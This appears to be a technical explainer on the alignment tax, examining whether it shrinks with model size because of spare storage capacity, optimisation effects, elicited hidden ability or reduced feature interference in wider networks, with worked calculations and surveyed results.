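# Spare capacity and task interference as explanations for an alignment tax that shrinks with model size

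## The alignment tax and the size pattern to be explained

An alignment tax is the loss of general capability from training a language model on preference or safety objectives. The loss seems to depend on model size. In 2021 and 2022, research groups at Google and Anthropic found that small models did worse on ordinary language tests after training to follow instructions or human preferences, while much larger models mostly did as well as before or better. One explanation is that a large network has unused capacity for the new objective, while a small one must give up something it already learned. The explanation matters in practice because much alignment research uses small models to save money, and its conclusions may not carry over to large ones.

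### Training stages

A language model is a neural network whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are counted in millions (M) or billions (B). Pretraining sets these numbers by making the network predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

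Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. It is called instruction tuning when the demonstrations cover many tasks phrased as instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates answers, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

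Most RLHF recipes also penalise drift away from the starting model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote the total reward as

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where r_PM is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model at the start. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, measures how far the two models' output probabilities have moved apart, and the coefficient λ_KL sets the price of that movement.

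### Defining the tax

Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out the basic definition in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the more aligned model scores less than Z, there is a performance tax on that capability. A higher score is a negative tax, or alignment bonus. (Leike's other two taxes, development effort and delay before release, play no part here.) Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, express the same idea as a subtraction, which in simplified notation reads

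$$T = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

where T is the tax and the two S terms are the model's scores on one stated suite of general tests, before and after safety training. A model that scored 62 before and 59 after has a tax of three points on those tests. It might have a different tax, or a bonus, on others.

The formula does not identify what causes the tax. Sun and colleagues study one mechanism, in which safety updates overlap with directions in parameter space that support older skills, but they say that data curation, badly specified objectives, over-cautious refusals, optimiser settings and benchmark sensitivity may also contribute. Any of these could vary with model size.

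The alignment tax also does not measure how much alignment the training achieved, which matters a great deal when comparing models of different sizes. A training run that changes nothing has a tax of zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one recipe lowers a small model's score by four points and a large model's by one. If the small model's rate of harmful answers fell from 40% to 5% while the large model's fell only to 25%, the large model may have lost less because the training changed it less.

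Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, deals with this by defining the tax as the capability a model loses when a stated method takes it from a stated starting state to a fixed safety target. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a looser remedy, judging each method on alignment gain and forgetting together.

Canale's pilot suggests that the correction matters. It applied one recipe to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B parameters and measured the compute each size needed to reach a target. With N for model size, the compute scaled as N^−0.05 for correcting false answers and as N^0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. The compute for a single training example rises roughly in proportion to N, so both exponents imply that larger models reached the target on fewer examples. Training every size on the same number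 of examples would therefore align the large models further than the small ones. If the tax grows with the amount of alignment, that comparison would overstate it for large models, and the tax would actually shrink with size more than it appeared to. These results cover only two behaviours under one method. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the pilot could not determine whether the compute needed rises or falls with model size.

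Canale found no published work that measured this kind of burden directly. Most studies compare two to five model sizes, and they define the safety level differently. The early observations have the same weakness.

### The early observations

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021) introduced FLAN, an instruction-tuned version of a 137B-parameter Google model. In a side experiment, Wei and colleagues tuned models of 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters on about 40 tasks, such as translation and sentiment classification. They then tested the models on kinds of task absent from the tuning mixture: commonsense reasoning, question answering from memory, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Tuning substantially improved performance on these held-out tasks for the 68B and 137B models but worsened it for the models at 8B and below.

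Wei and colleagues conjectured that learning the 40 or so tasks might fill a small model's entire capacity, leaving none for new tasks. A larger model would use some of its capacity on the same tasks, but it would also learn to follow instructions and could use its remaining capacity to apply that skill to new tasks. This is an early statement of the spare-capacity hypothesis, which is central to this subject.

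The paper offered this as one potential explanation and did not test it. Some details of the set-up make it less obvious. Tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 250 million tokens, which is roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion used to pretrain the 137B model. That is not much text to fill the capacity of an eight-billion-parameter model. The paper also gives a single learning rate for its tuning runs, which could have suited the largest model but not the smallest. The training was ordinary instruction tuning, with no preference or safety objective, so the result is closely related to the alignment tax but is not an instance of it. Later work varied the number of tasks directly.

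The alignment version came the next year. InstructGPT's scores had already dropped on some public benchmarks, and OpenAI had recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the RLHF stage. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness without this mixing, on models from 13M to 52B parameters. They averaged accuracy over seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and text completion, both zero-shot, where the prompt holds only the question, and few-shot, where it also holds some solved examples.

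Small models had what the paper calls severe alignment taxes. The 13B and 52B models did better than their base versions zero-shot and about the same few-shot. Bai and colleagues warned that extrapolating from alignment work on small models alone could be misleading. They suspected that the pattern was related to two known advantages of larger models, which fine-tune more effectively and are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of old skills during new training.

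Bai and colleagues' set-up disadvantaged small models for reasons other than capacity. Almost all of the human comparisons used text written by 52B models, so a reward model trained on them had to score text unlike its training data when it judged a much smaller model's output. They noted the origin of the data as a caveat to the size result. They also reported that small models were generally harder to keep stable in training.

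The KL penalty did almost nothing to keep any of the models near its starting point. λ_KL was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 on the reward model's scale. By the paper's conversion from scores to preferences, a difference of 0.1 moves the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer from 50% to about 52.5%. A small model under a stronger penalty might have kept more of its skills, though it might also have learned less from the feedback.

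The multiple-choice format that Bai and colleagues used also tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones, which made some results jump suddenly as size increased. The crossover at around 10B parameters is therefore better read as specific to those models and tests. An earlier experiment that used a prompt instead of training had suggested that alignment reduces performance more in small models than in large ones, which lost little.

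Later measurements support the pattern only in part. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low to moderate forgetting from instruction tuning, with less of it in larger models. But improvements on old skills also tended to be smaller in larger models, which is the opposite of a bonus that grows with size. *CapTrack* (2026) groups models into small, medium and large and finds no monotonic relation between size and forgetting overall, although small models lost more on citation-related behaviour.

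*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports a case in which the tax grew with model size. It compares base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 on forecasting simulated series that rise and then crash. At the longest forecasting horizon, post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of series at 70B parameters and 63% at 405B. The test is narrow, and the damage did not appear on a control set of straight-line series. Still, the shrinking tax is a tendency found in some model families under some training recipes, and a good explanation should leave room for the exceptions.

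### A recent case from creative writing

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) shows the size pattern within single model families, where architecture and data vary less than between families. Sui gave each model the opening of a professionally written story and compared the writer's next sentence with a continuation of equal length that the model generated. The same model scored both for surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token. A human-to-model ratio of 2 means that the human sentence had twice the average surprisal per token.

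The ratios below are medians for stories from *The New Yorker*. "Instruct" is the post-trained version, and the last column gives the rise from base to instruct.

| Model | Base ratio | Instruct ratio | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 2.19 | 2.48 | 13% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 50% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 39% |
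| Gemma-3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.15 | 3.29 | 53% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% |

Within a family, the base ratio changes by at most 0.13 between the smallest and largest model. The pattern therefore comes from a decrease in what post-training adds, not from small base models being further from human writing. The decrease is steep and steady in OLMo-2, while in Gemma-3 nearly all of it happens between 4B and 12B.

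Sui calls this added gap an alignment tax. It measures how much more predictable a model's own prose becomes relative to human prose, as measured by that model, and is not a capability score. Training may also have been partly intended to narrow the output, in which case the tax is hard to separate from the intended effect.

Self-scoring inflates the numbers too. When Sui had a separate model score the continuations of four instruct models, the ratios fell to between 1.02 and 1.16. That check included no base models, so the evidence for the trend with size comes only from self-scoring. In OLMo-3, the change from post-training grew with size on a related measure of how heavily a continuation depends on the preceding story at its less predictable words.

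Llama-3.1-8B is the hardest case to explain by size alone. Post-training did not raise its ratio, which went from 2.17 to 2.13, while the ratio for OLMo-2, a model of nearly the same size, rose by 38%. A larger parameter count does not explain why Llama's ratio failed to rise. The training recipe or less alignment training could explain it, but Sui's comparison does not hold either one fixed.

### Three candidate explanations

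The lack-of-capacity explanation generalizes a conjecture by Wei and colleagues. According to this explanation, a small network cannot hold both its old skills and the new objective, so it loses some of the old skills. If so, no choice of training settings would fully remove the tax, because the limit lies in the network.

The optimisation-damage explanation attributes lost skills to the training process. A small model might have enough capacity for everything and still lose skills because the learning rate was too high or because the feedback came from a much larger model's text. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) tends to support this explanation. It found that forgetting became catastrophic above a critical learning rate, and it concluded from a comparison across model sizes that limited capacity alone does not explain the forgetting. Larger models in the study also needed careful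 settings.

The remaining candidate explanation is hidden ability. Post-training may partly be elicitation, meaning that it makes a model show abilities it already has. Lambert argues that base models have much more ability than they display, because they only continue text, and that the base model determines most of the finished model's potential. Lambert expects this view to hold best for lighter post-training, since developers now spend far more compute on that stage. If larger base models have more hidden ability, the same training improves them more, and the improvement can mask a loss that is still there.

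This last possibility complicates every result above because the change in a model's score combines what it lost and what it gained. The tax could therefore shrink with size even if large and small models lost the same amount. Spare capacity alone predicts no tax in large models, but it does not predict the bonus that Bai and colleagues found, at least zero-shot. Wei and colleagues needed a second factor, learning to follow instructions, to explain the bonus they found.

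## The spare-capacity hypothesis and how much storage alignment needs

### The chain of premises

Wei and colleagues' conjecture, that a set of new tasks can use up a small model's capacity, generalises to a chain of four premises:

1. A network with N parameters has a finite capacity, C(N).
2. Pretraining uses part of it, U(N), and leaves C(N) − U(N) spare.
3. Reaching a given level of alignment demands some amount, D.
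4. Displacement begins when D exceeds C(N) − U(N), because the network can then hold the new objective only by giving up something old.

These premises explain when a tax starts. For the tax to shrink with size, the spare amount must also grow faster than the demand. Suppose that capacity is c bits per parameter, that pretraining fills the same fraction u of it at every size, and that D does not depend on size. The spare amount is then (1 − u)cN, and displacement stops above a crossover size of

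$$N^{*} = \frac{D}{(1-u)\,c}$$

Canale built a toy model on a similar idea. In it, corrections to a model's behaviour add up to a burden B, and the headroom left for capability is H = 1 − B/N, where N is the number of weights. The simulation starts with 384 weights and a burden of 180, so about 53% is free. Canale chose the numbers for illustration and warned that headroom is a conceptual budget. Real corrections do not lock particular weights, and the tax spreads over the whole network.

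*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) states the hypothesis, calling the tax a capacity constraint that wider models and better training data resolve. But its evidence does not fit a limit on total storage very well. The paper classifies attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, as cooperative or not. Only 3% of heads were cooperative in Qwen2.5 at 1.5B parameters, compared with 100% in a Qwen3 model of similar size, and the paper attributes the change to training data. It also reports that wider networks have a smaller tax at a fixed parameter count, which a limit on total storage would not predict.

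### Unavoidable and avoidable loss

The following identity separates the gains and losses that make up a change in test scores:

$$\Delta = E - (L_{u} + L_{a})$$

Here Δ is the measured change in score, which is the tax with its sign reversed. E is the elicitation gain, L_u is the unavoidable loss and L_a is the avoidable loss.

Loss means skill that the base model had and the trained model lacks. Let θ be a setting of all N parameters, L(θ) the loss at that setting, A(θ) its level of alignment and a the level required. Then

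$$L_{u} = \min_{\theta:\,A(\theta)\,\ge\,a} L(\theta), \qquad L_{a} = L(\theta_{\text{trained}}) - L_{u}$$

The unavoidable loss is therefore the smallest loss that a model of that size could achieve at the required alignment level with any setting of its weights, including settings that no known training method would find.

The spare-capacity hypothesis is that L_u is substantial in small networks and close to zero in large ones. It does not cover L_a, which a badly chosen learning rate increases, or E, which a large stock of hidden ability increases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model's score falls by four points and that E is two points, so the total loss is six. If all six are unavoidable, no recipe could do better at that alignment level without a larger elicitation gain. If all six are avoidable, a perfect recipe would turn the four-point drop into a two-point gain.

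This definition makes the hypothesis easier to refute than to confirm. L_u is zero for a network if even one training run reaches the required alignment without any loss, whereas a hundred damaging runs show only that L_u is no larger than the smallest loss among them.

E can also be negative. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on obscure facts and noted that a refusal policy can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge in heavily safety-tuned models. The facts may still be in the weights, but they are scored as missing. Post-training can also teach new skills, and their contribution must be subtracted from Δ for the identity to hold.

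### Measuring storage in bits per parameter

Ordinary text is poorly suited to measuring capacity because nobody knows exactly how much information it contains, or how much of it a model could infer instead of storing. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using fictional people, each with a randomly chosen name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The choices came from lists of known length, so each person's details contained about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name.

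Allen-Zhu and Li turned these facts into English sentences and trained networks of 1M to 0.5B parameters on them from scratch. They then measured the prediction loss on only the words that carried the facts. For n people and N parameters, the storage per parameter is

$$R = \frac{n}{N}\left[\log_2\frac{K}{e^{p_1}} + \log_2\frac{S}{e^{p_2}}\right]$$

where K is the number of possible names (160 million), S is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and p₁ and p₂ are the losses on names and attributes. If the network recalls every attribute perfectly, p₂ is zero and the last term equals the full 47.6 bits. A million people recalled perfectly come to about 55 million bits, including their names.

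When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the most any network stored fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits had almost no effect, so the networks storing 2 bits per parameter were using about a quarter of the space in the rounded weights.

In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2026) measured storage by training models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to infer. A sequence of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely options, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions make it possible to compress the sequence to 100 bits, the model must have stored the other 604. As the training set grows, the total number of stored bits rises until the network is full. By this method,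 GPT-style models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise individual examples until they are full, then memorise less in this way and begin to generalise.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) pretrained a 2.2M-parameter model on English text, then trained all its weights on random sequences. The model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, about as much as a network trained on random sequences from the start. This measures total capacity rather than spare capacity, because the model could have made room by overwriting what it had learned about English.

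Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, questioned whether storage grows linearly with parameters. They tuned one-layer networks extensively on up to 49,920 random facts. The width needed to memorise all the facts grew only with the logarithm of their number, but every new entity needed its own row in the vocabulary table, which reached 99% of all parameters in the largest case. Counting all parameters, the networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes, with signs of levelling off. This rate is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, so the dispute concerns the parameters outside the vocabulary table.

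At the low end, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that small networks memorising random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter. It did not search for the training stage at which each network stored the most, and it reports its values as amounts achieved, not upper limits.

All of these experiments measured how much a training method managed to store, but L_u depends on the best weight setting that exists, so the real ceiling may be higher than 2 bits per parameter. Using that figure therefore probably favours the spare-capacity hypothesis by understating how much networks can store.

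Some evidence also suggests that the first premise holds in ordinary models. Across 93 open models from 135M to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li found that recall of obscure facts rose with the logarithm of size. Among 100 models with known release dates, a later date brought no detectable improvement. Better training methods apparently do not let a model of a given size store many more facts.

The third premise requires skills and facts to share the same storage capacity. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained small models to memorise company records and also either to classify product reviews or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models memorised fewer facts than they did without the extra task, and accuracy on the extra task fell slightly. Skills therefore seem to use some of a network's capacity, at least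 when the network is already near its limit.

### What alignment demands

Suppose a dataset contains 160,000 pairs of answers, each labeled with the one a person preferred. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so the labels carry at most 160,000 bits. A 1B-parameter model that stores 2 bits per parameter can hold 2 billion bits, so the labels would take up at most 0.008% of its capacity. That share rises to 0.08% for a 100M model and about 0.6% for a 13M model, the smallest that Bai and colleagues trained.

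Alignment probably needs less storage than this. Some labels reflect mistakes or personal disagreements that the model doesn't need to store, and a few general preferences could account for many of the others.

In RLHF, though, the language model learns from the reward model's scores, not from the labels. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives a way to count the information in those scores. In the usual policy-gradient methods, the reward affects an update only through a single number for each answer, so the update can carry no more information about the reward than that number does. That is about one bit if answers are scored only as right or wrong. A training run with 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was trained on 5.3 million scored attempts, or about 5.3 million bits.

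A reward model's score can carry more information than a right-or-wrong judgment. If it has 16 distinguishable levels, each score could carry up to four bits, so a long RLHF run could transmit more information than the original human labels contain. The excess would come from the reward model's pretraining and errors.

Experiments with small adapters support these low estimates. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, called an adapter. Thinking Machines Lab found that the smallest kind of adapter, with about 3M parameters on an 8B model, learned maths by reinforcement learning as well as training all the weights did. Tan and colleagues trained a similar adapter with 1.15M parameters on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and it stored about 2.3 million bits of random data, 14 times the most the 160,000 labels could contain. An adapter can also be added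 into the original weight matrices, which leaves the model with the same number of parameters.

Demonstration text contains far more information. Thinking Machines Lab puts the usual loss of language models at about 1 bit per token, so memorising 100,000 demonstrations of 500 tokens each would take up to about 50 million bits. That is 2.5% of a 1B model's capacity and 25% of a 100M model's.

The same calculation applies to Wei and colleagues' instruction tuning, which used about 250 million tokens. Memorising all of them would take at most 1.5% of the capacity of their 8B model but about 30% for their 422M model. A lack of storage could conceivably explain the damage to the 422M model, but it is a poor explanation for the damage to the 8B model.

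These figures are overestimates because, as Thinking Machines Lab points out, a model does not need to memorise demonstrations to learn from them. Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on three-digit addition. At the same accuracy, the supervised model had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as the reinforcement-learning model, so the extra information evidently was not needed for the skill.

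Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, estimated more directly how much storage alignment needs. They looked for the shortest computer program that, given a base model's weights, reaches a certain score on a task. The program might contain a compressed prompt, some training examples or an adapter. On a test of following instructions, base models of 3B, 7B and 32B parameters reached their best scores with programs of roughly 10 million bits, or a little over a megabyte. Shorter programs may exist, so this is an upper bound on the length needed for those scores.

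The results for maths were less clear. A program of only 4,358 bits raised the 32B model's accuracy on school maths problems to 72.2%, but the 3B model reached its best score only with about 50 billion bits, roughly the space needed to store all of its weights at 16 bits each. Some improvements may require a lot of new information, or the search may have failed to find a shorter program.

The table gives these amounts as shares of capacity at 2 bits per parameter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test a 100M or 1B model, and a smaller model might need a longer program because it has less to build on.

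| Upper estimate of demand | Bits | 100M model | 1B model | 10B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 preference labels | 160,000 | 0.08% | 0.008% | 0.0008% |
| 5.3 million answers scored right or wrong | 5.3 million | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| Program for following instructions | 10 million | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 50 million tokens of demonstrations | 50 million | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |

### Almost full, or short of something else

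If preference labels displace older skills for lack of storage, small models must be almost completely full. A 1B model would have to be more than 99.992% full before 160,000 bits failed to fit. Bai and colleagues saw the tax disappear at around 10B parameters, and the crossover formula with D = 160,000 and c = 2 matches that only under an even stricter condition, that pretraining leaves just eight millionths of the capacity free at every size. With 50 million bits of demonstrations, the free share would still be only 0.25%.

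Small models could be close to their storage limit. Compute-optimal pretraining uses about 20 tokens per parameter. At roughly 1 bit per token, that text carries about 20 bits per parameter, several times what networks stored in any of the experiments above, and overtrained models are trained on much more. But even this much text may not fill a network. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed many presentations of each fact to reach peak storage, and surrounding the facts with useless text reduced storage further. Experiments on saturated models test more directly whether small models are full.

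Even a completely full network would not have to lose much. The 160,000 bits would hold the attributes of about 3,400 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, and a 100M network has room for about 4 million. L_u is the smallest possible loss, which means giving up whatever matters least to the tests, such as obscure facts or memorised passages. Losing those would hardly produce the severe taxes that Bai and colleagues measured on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning.

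The storage explanation is even less likely for reasoning tests, because Li argues that skills, unlike facts, can be stored more efficiently as training improves. Li cites the "Densing Law", an empirical trend under which a 7B model from 2026 matches a 70B model from 2023 on reasoning tasks. If so, the older 7B models performed far below what their size allowed, and different weights could probably have given them both the old skills and the new objective. The comparison is not exact, because architectures have also changed.

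Alternatively, the scarce resource might be separate directions for representing features, or the computation a network can do in a single pass, rather than raw storage. The capacity explanation could still hold in either case, but counting bits would not measure the shortage.

### What must be stored and what training changes

The storage estimate is an upper limit on how much a network must learn to satisfy the new objective, but training may change more of the network than that learning requires.

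Fine-tuning can change a model's weights in a way that takes a hundred times more space to describe than the data that caused the change. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss a method that compresses the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about 1 bit per parameter. For a 3B model that is about 3 billion bits, while their largest fine-tuning dataset contained about 30 million bits. A program's short length can also be a misleading guide to how much room a network needs. Some of their programs contain training examples and rerun the fine-tuning each time, whereas a finished model has to express the result in its weights.

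Lu and colleagues used ordinary training to teach a model one set of facts and then another, without repeating the first. The model memorised 76.1% of book authors when trained only on those, and 20.9% of company longitudes when trained only on those. When it learned the longitudes first and the authors second, it ended with 13.1% of the authors and none of the longitudes. The model had room for three-quarters of the author facts, so it was far from full when it lost the longitudes, and most of that loss was probably avoidable.

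## Room in representation space: why wider networks may interfere less

Counting bits suggests that even a small network could store what alignment adds. But the network must also keep the new behaviour separate from its old skills while it runs, and the width of its layers may limit how well it can do this. Width is the number of values a layer uses to represent each token, usually between a few hundred and several thousand. If many skills share a narrow layer, training one of them may disturb the others. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) expresses this idea as a formula in which part of the tax falls in proportion to width.

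### Features as directions

A layer of width d represents each token as a list of d numbers, or a vector in a d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in this space, and the vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. Later layers can read a feature's strength from how far the vector a extends along the feature's direction b, which is their inner product, ⟨a, b⟩.

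When a network represents two features as directions at right angles, the strength of one does not affect the reading of the other. But a d-dimensional space has only d directions that are all at right angles to each other. Networks appear to represent many more than d features by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study from Anthropic, examined this in very small networks, where each feature often took up only a fraction of a dimension.

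Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case of superposition, in which two features share one dimension, the first stored as +1 and the second as −1. The sign identifies a feature that appears alone, but if both appear, they cancel and neither can be detected. When each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, this happens on one input in 10,000, whereas a network that did not represent the second feature would be wrong on one input in 100. Superposition therefore works well for rare features. It also needs a nonlinear step that cuts off negative readings, because a linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are.

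### Overlap and width

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. If we choose the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the other direction's first coordinate. For random directions, the squares of the other direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and by symmetry have the same average, so the mean squared overlap is 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.031 at a width of 1,024 and 0.011 at 8,192.

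Arranging features carefully can hardly lower this average when they greatly outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − d)/d on the total squared overlap among n directions of equal length. Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives a minimum average very close to 1/d.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) looked for this pattern in four families of open models with about 100M to 70B parameters. It treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, represented by that token's vector in the output matrix. The mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. The part of the prediction loss that depends on size fell as d^−0.91, close to the exponent of −1 in the paper's toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites further language-model experiments that support the inverse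 relation.

This is good evidence about token vectors, but applying 1/d to whole skills such as refusal and arithmetic is an extrapolation. Shi and colleagues caution that the measurements do not show what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

Width also grows much more slowly than parameter count. Liu and colleagues estimate that parameter count grew with width d as d^2.52 in the Chinchilla models, a family that DeepMind trained to study scaling. By that estimate, a model with ten times the parameters is about 2.5 times as wide, and its mean squared overlap is 60% lower. Widening a model from 1,024 to 8,192 would take about 190 times as many parameters.

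### Young's tax rate

Young considers a single layer of a base model and the average shift, δ, that safety training causes in its vectors. The theory has three other ingredients:

- The safety direction, v\*, is a vector of length one. Movement along it makes the model safer.
- Each capability i has a direction, c_i, along which the score for that capability rises fastest. Together these directions span the capability subspace, C.
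- The shift cannot be longer than a budget, B, which stands in for the KL penalty.

For small shifts, the gain in safety and the change in capability i are

$$\Delta_S = \langle v^*, \delta\rangle, \qquad \Delta_{C_i} = \langle c_i, \delta\rangle$$

The tax rate is the squared length of the part of v\* that lies in the capability subspace:

$$\tau = \lVert P_C\, v^* \rVert^2$$

where P_C is the projection onto C. A rate of 0 means that safety is at right angles to every capability. A rate of 1 means that v\* lies wholly inside the subspace, so the model cannot become safer without some capability changing. For a single capability the rate is the squared cosine of the angle, which is 0.25 at 60°. The rates of several capabilities do not simply add up unless their directions are at right angles to each other.

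Despite its name, τ does not measure how many test points are lost, because that also depends on how far training moves the model and how sensitive each test is to that movement. Young scales every c_i to length one, which discards the sensitivity, so scores on two tests with the same τ can fall by very different amounts. Sensitivity could also change with model size.

Young shows that the largest safety gain with no change in any capability is

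$$\Delta_S^{\text{free}} = B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

With τ at 0.25, this is 87% of the gain that the budget could otherwise provide. If the required safety gain is no larger than this, the unavoidable loss, as defined earlier, is zero in Young's model. Training that moves straight along v\* may still damage capabilities, but a different shift would have avoided the damage, which is why some methods project safety updates away from capability directions.

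### The trade-off curve and the missing sign

With one capability at an angle α to safety, movement outside the plane of the two directions changes neither, so the problem reduces to a circle of radius B. The largest safety gain for a chosen change in capability is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

Let B be 1 and α be 120°. Safety can rise by 0.87 with capability held constant, but the full gain of 1 lowers capability by 0.5. At 60°, safety can still rise by 0.87 with capability held constant, but the full gain raises capability by 0.5. Young's τ is 0.25 in both cases because squaring removes the sign, so it can't show whether safety training harms or improves a capability.

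The paper's interpretation conflicts with its formula. At an angle of zero, the formula becomes Δ_S = Δ_C, so safety and capability rise together. Yet Young calls this case an unavoidable trade-off, an "entangled regime" in which each gain in safety brings an almost equal loss of capability. That description fits an angle of 180°, where Δ_S = −Δ_C.

Young discusses a "negative tax", in which improving a capability also makes the model safer, so the geometry allows an alignment bonus. But the signed overlap, ⟨v\*, c_i⟩, would be a better predictor than its square, because a large τ for some task could mean either a severe tax or a large bonus.

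### How the rate depends on width

Young divides the overlap between safety and a capability into two parts. The intrinsic part, γ_i, would remain even in an infinitely wide network, because safety and the capability draw on the same skill. Young's example is persuasive writing, which needs the same understanding of a reader's beliefs as manipulation does. The accidental part exists only because many features have to fit into a limited number of dimensions.

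Suppose that m′ capabilities overlap with safety only by accident and have random directions. They span a subspace of m′ dimensions, and on average a fraction m′/d of the squared length of any given direction falls inside such a subspace. This gives the scaling result

$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}, \qquad \tau_0 = \sum_i \gamma_i^2$$

where τ₀ is the part that scaling cannot remove. With m′ = 100, the accidental part is about 0.098 at a width of 1,024 and 0.012 at 8,192.

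The outcome depends on whether wider models also have more capabilities to protect. Young distinguishes cases where the number of capabilities stays constant, grows more slowly than width, or grows in proportion to width. The table shows the accidental part in each case, starting from 100 capabilities at a width of 1,024 and using the square root of width as an example of slower growth.

| Width | Constant number | Grows with √d | Grows with d |
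|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 4,096 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.098 |
| 8,192 | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.098 |

In the last column, the model gains capabilities as fast as it gains dimensions, and the accidental tax does not fall at all.

A comparison of models on the same tests seems to belong in the first column. Each test score has only one direction of steepest rise, so the seven tests that Bai and colleagues averaged would make m′ at most 7. The accidental part would then be less than 0.01 even at a width of 1,024. With 100 capabilities and no intrinsic overlap, the safety gain available without any capability loss would be 95% of the maximum at a width of 1,024 and 99.4% at 8,192. A difference of that size does not easily explain a severe tax in small models and none in large ones.

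Counting more capabilities makes the rate larger, but counting every feature as a capability to preserve would normally make τ equal to 1 at any width. This is because superposition gives a layer more features than dimensions, so their directions normally fill the whole space. In the toy model Liu and colleagues studied, the number of strongly represented features grew roughly as d²/2, faster than width. Young's formula therefore needs a list of capabilities much shorter than the list of features, and it gives no rule for choosing one.

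The proof also requires the number of capabilities multiplied by the largest accidental overlap to be less than 1, and these examples do not meet that condition. With 100 capabilities, even the typical overlap gives a product of about 3 at a width of 1,024 and 1.1 at 8,192. The average of m′/d still holds for random directions, but the theorem's bound on the error does not apply.

Even where the formula holds, it predicts a smooth decline in the tax, with no particular size at which the tax disappears. The storage version of the hypothesis does predict such a crossover size.

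### Accidental overlap can help as well as harm

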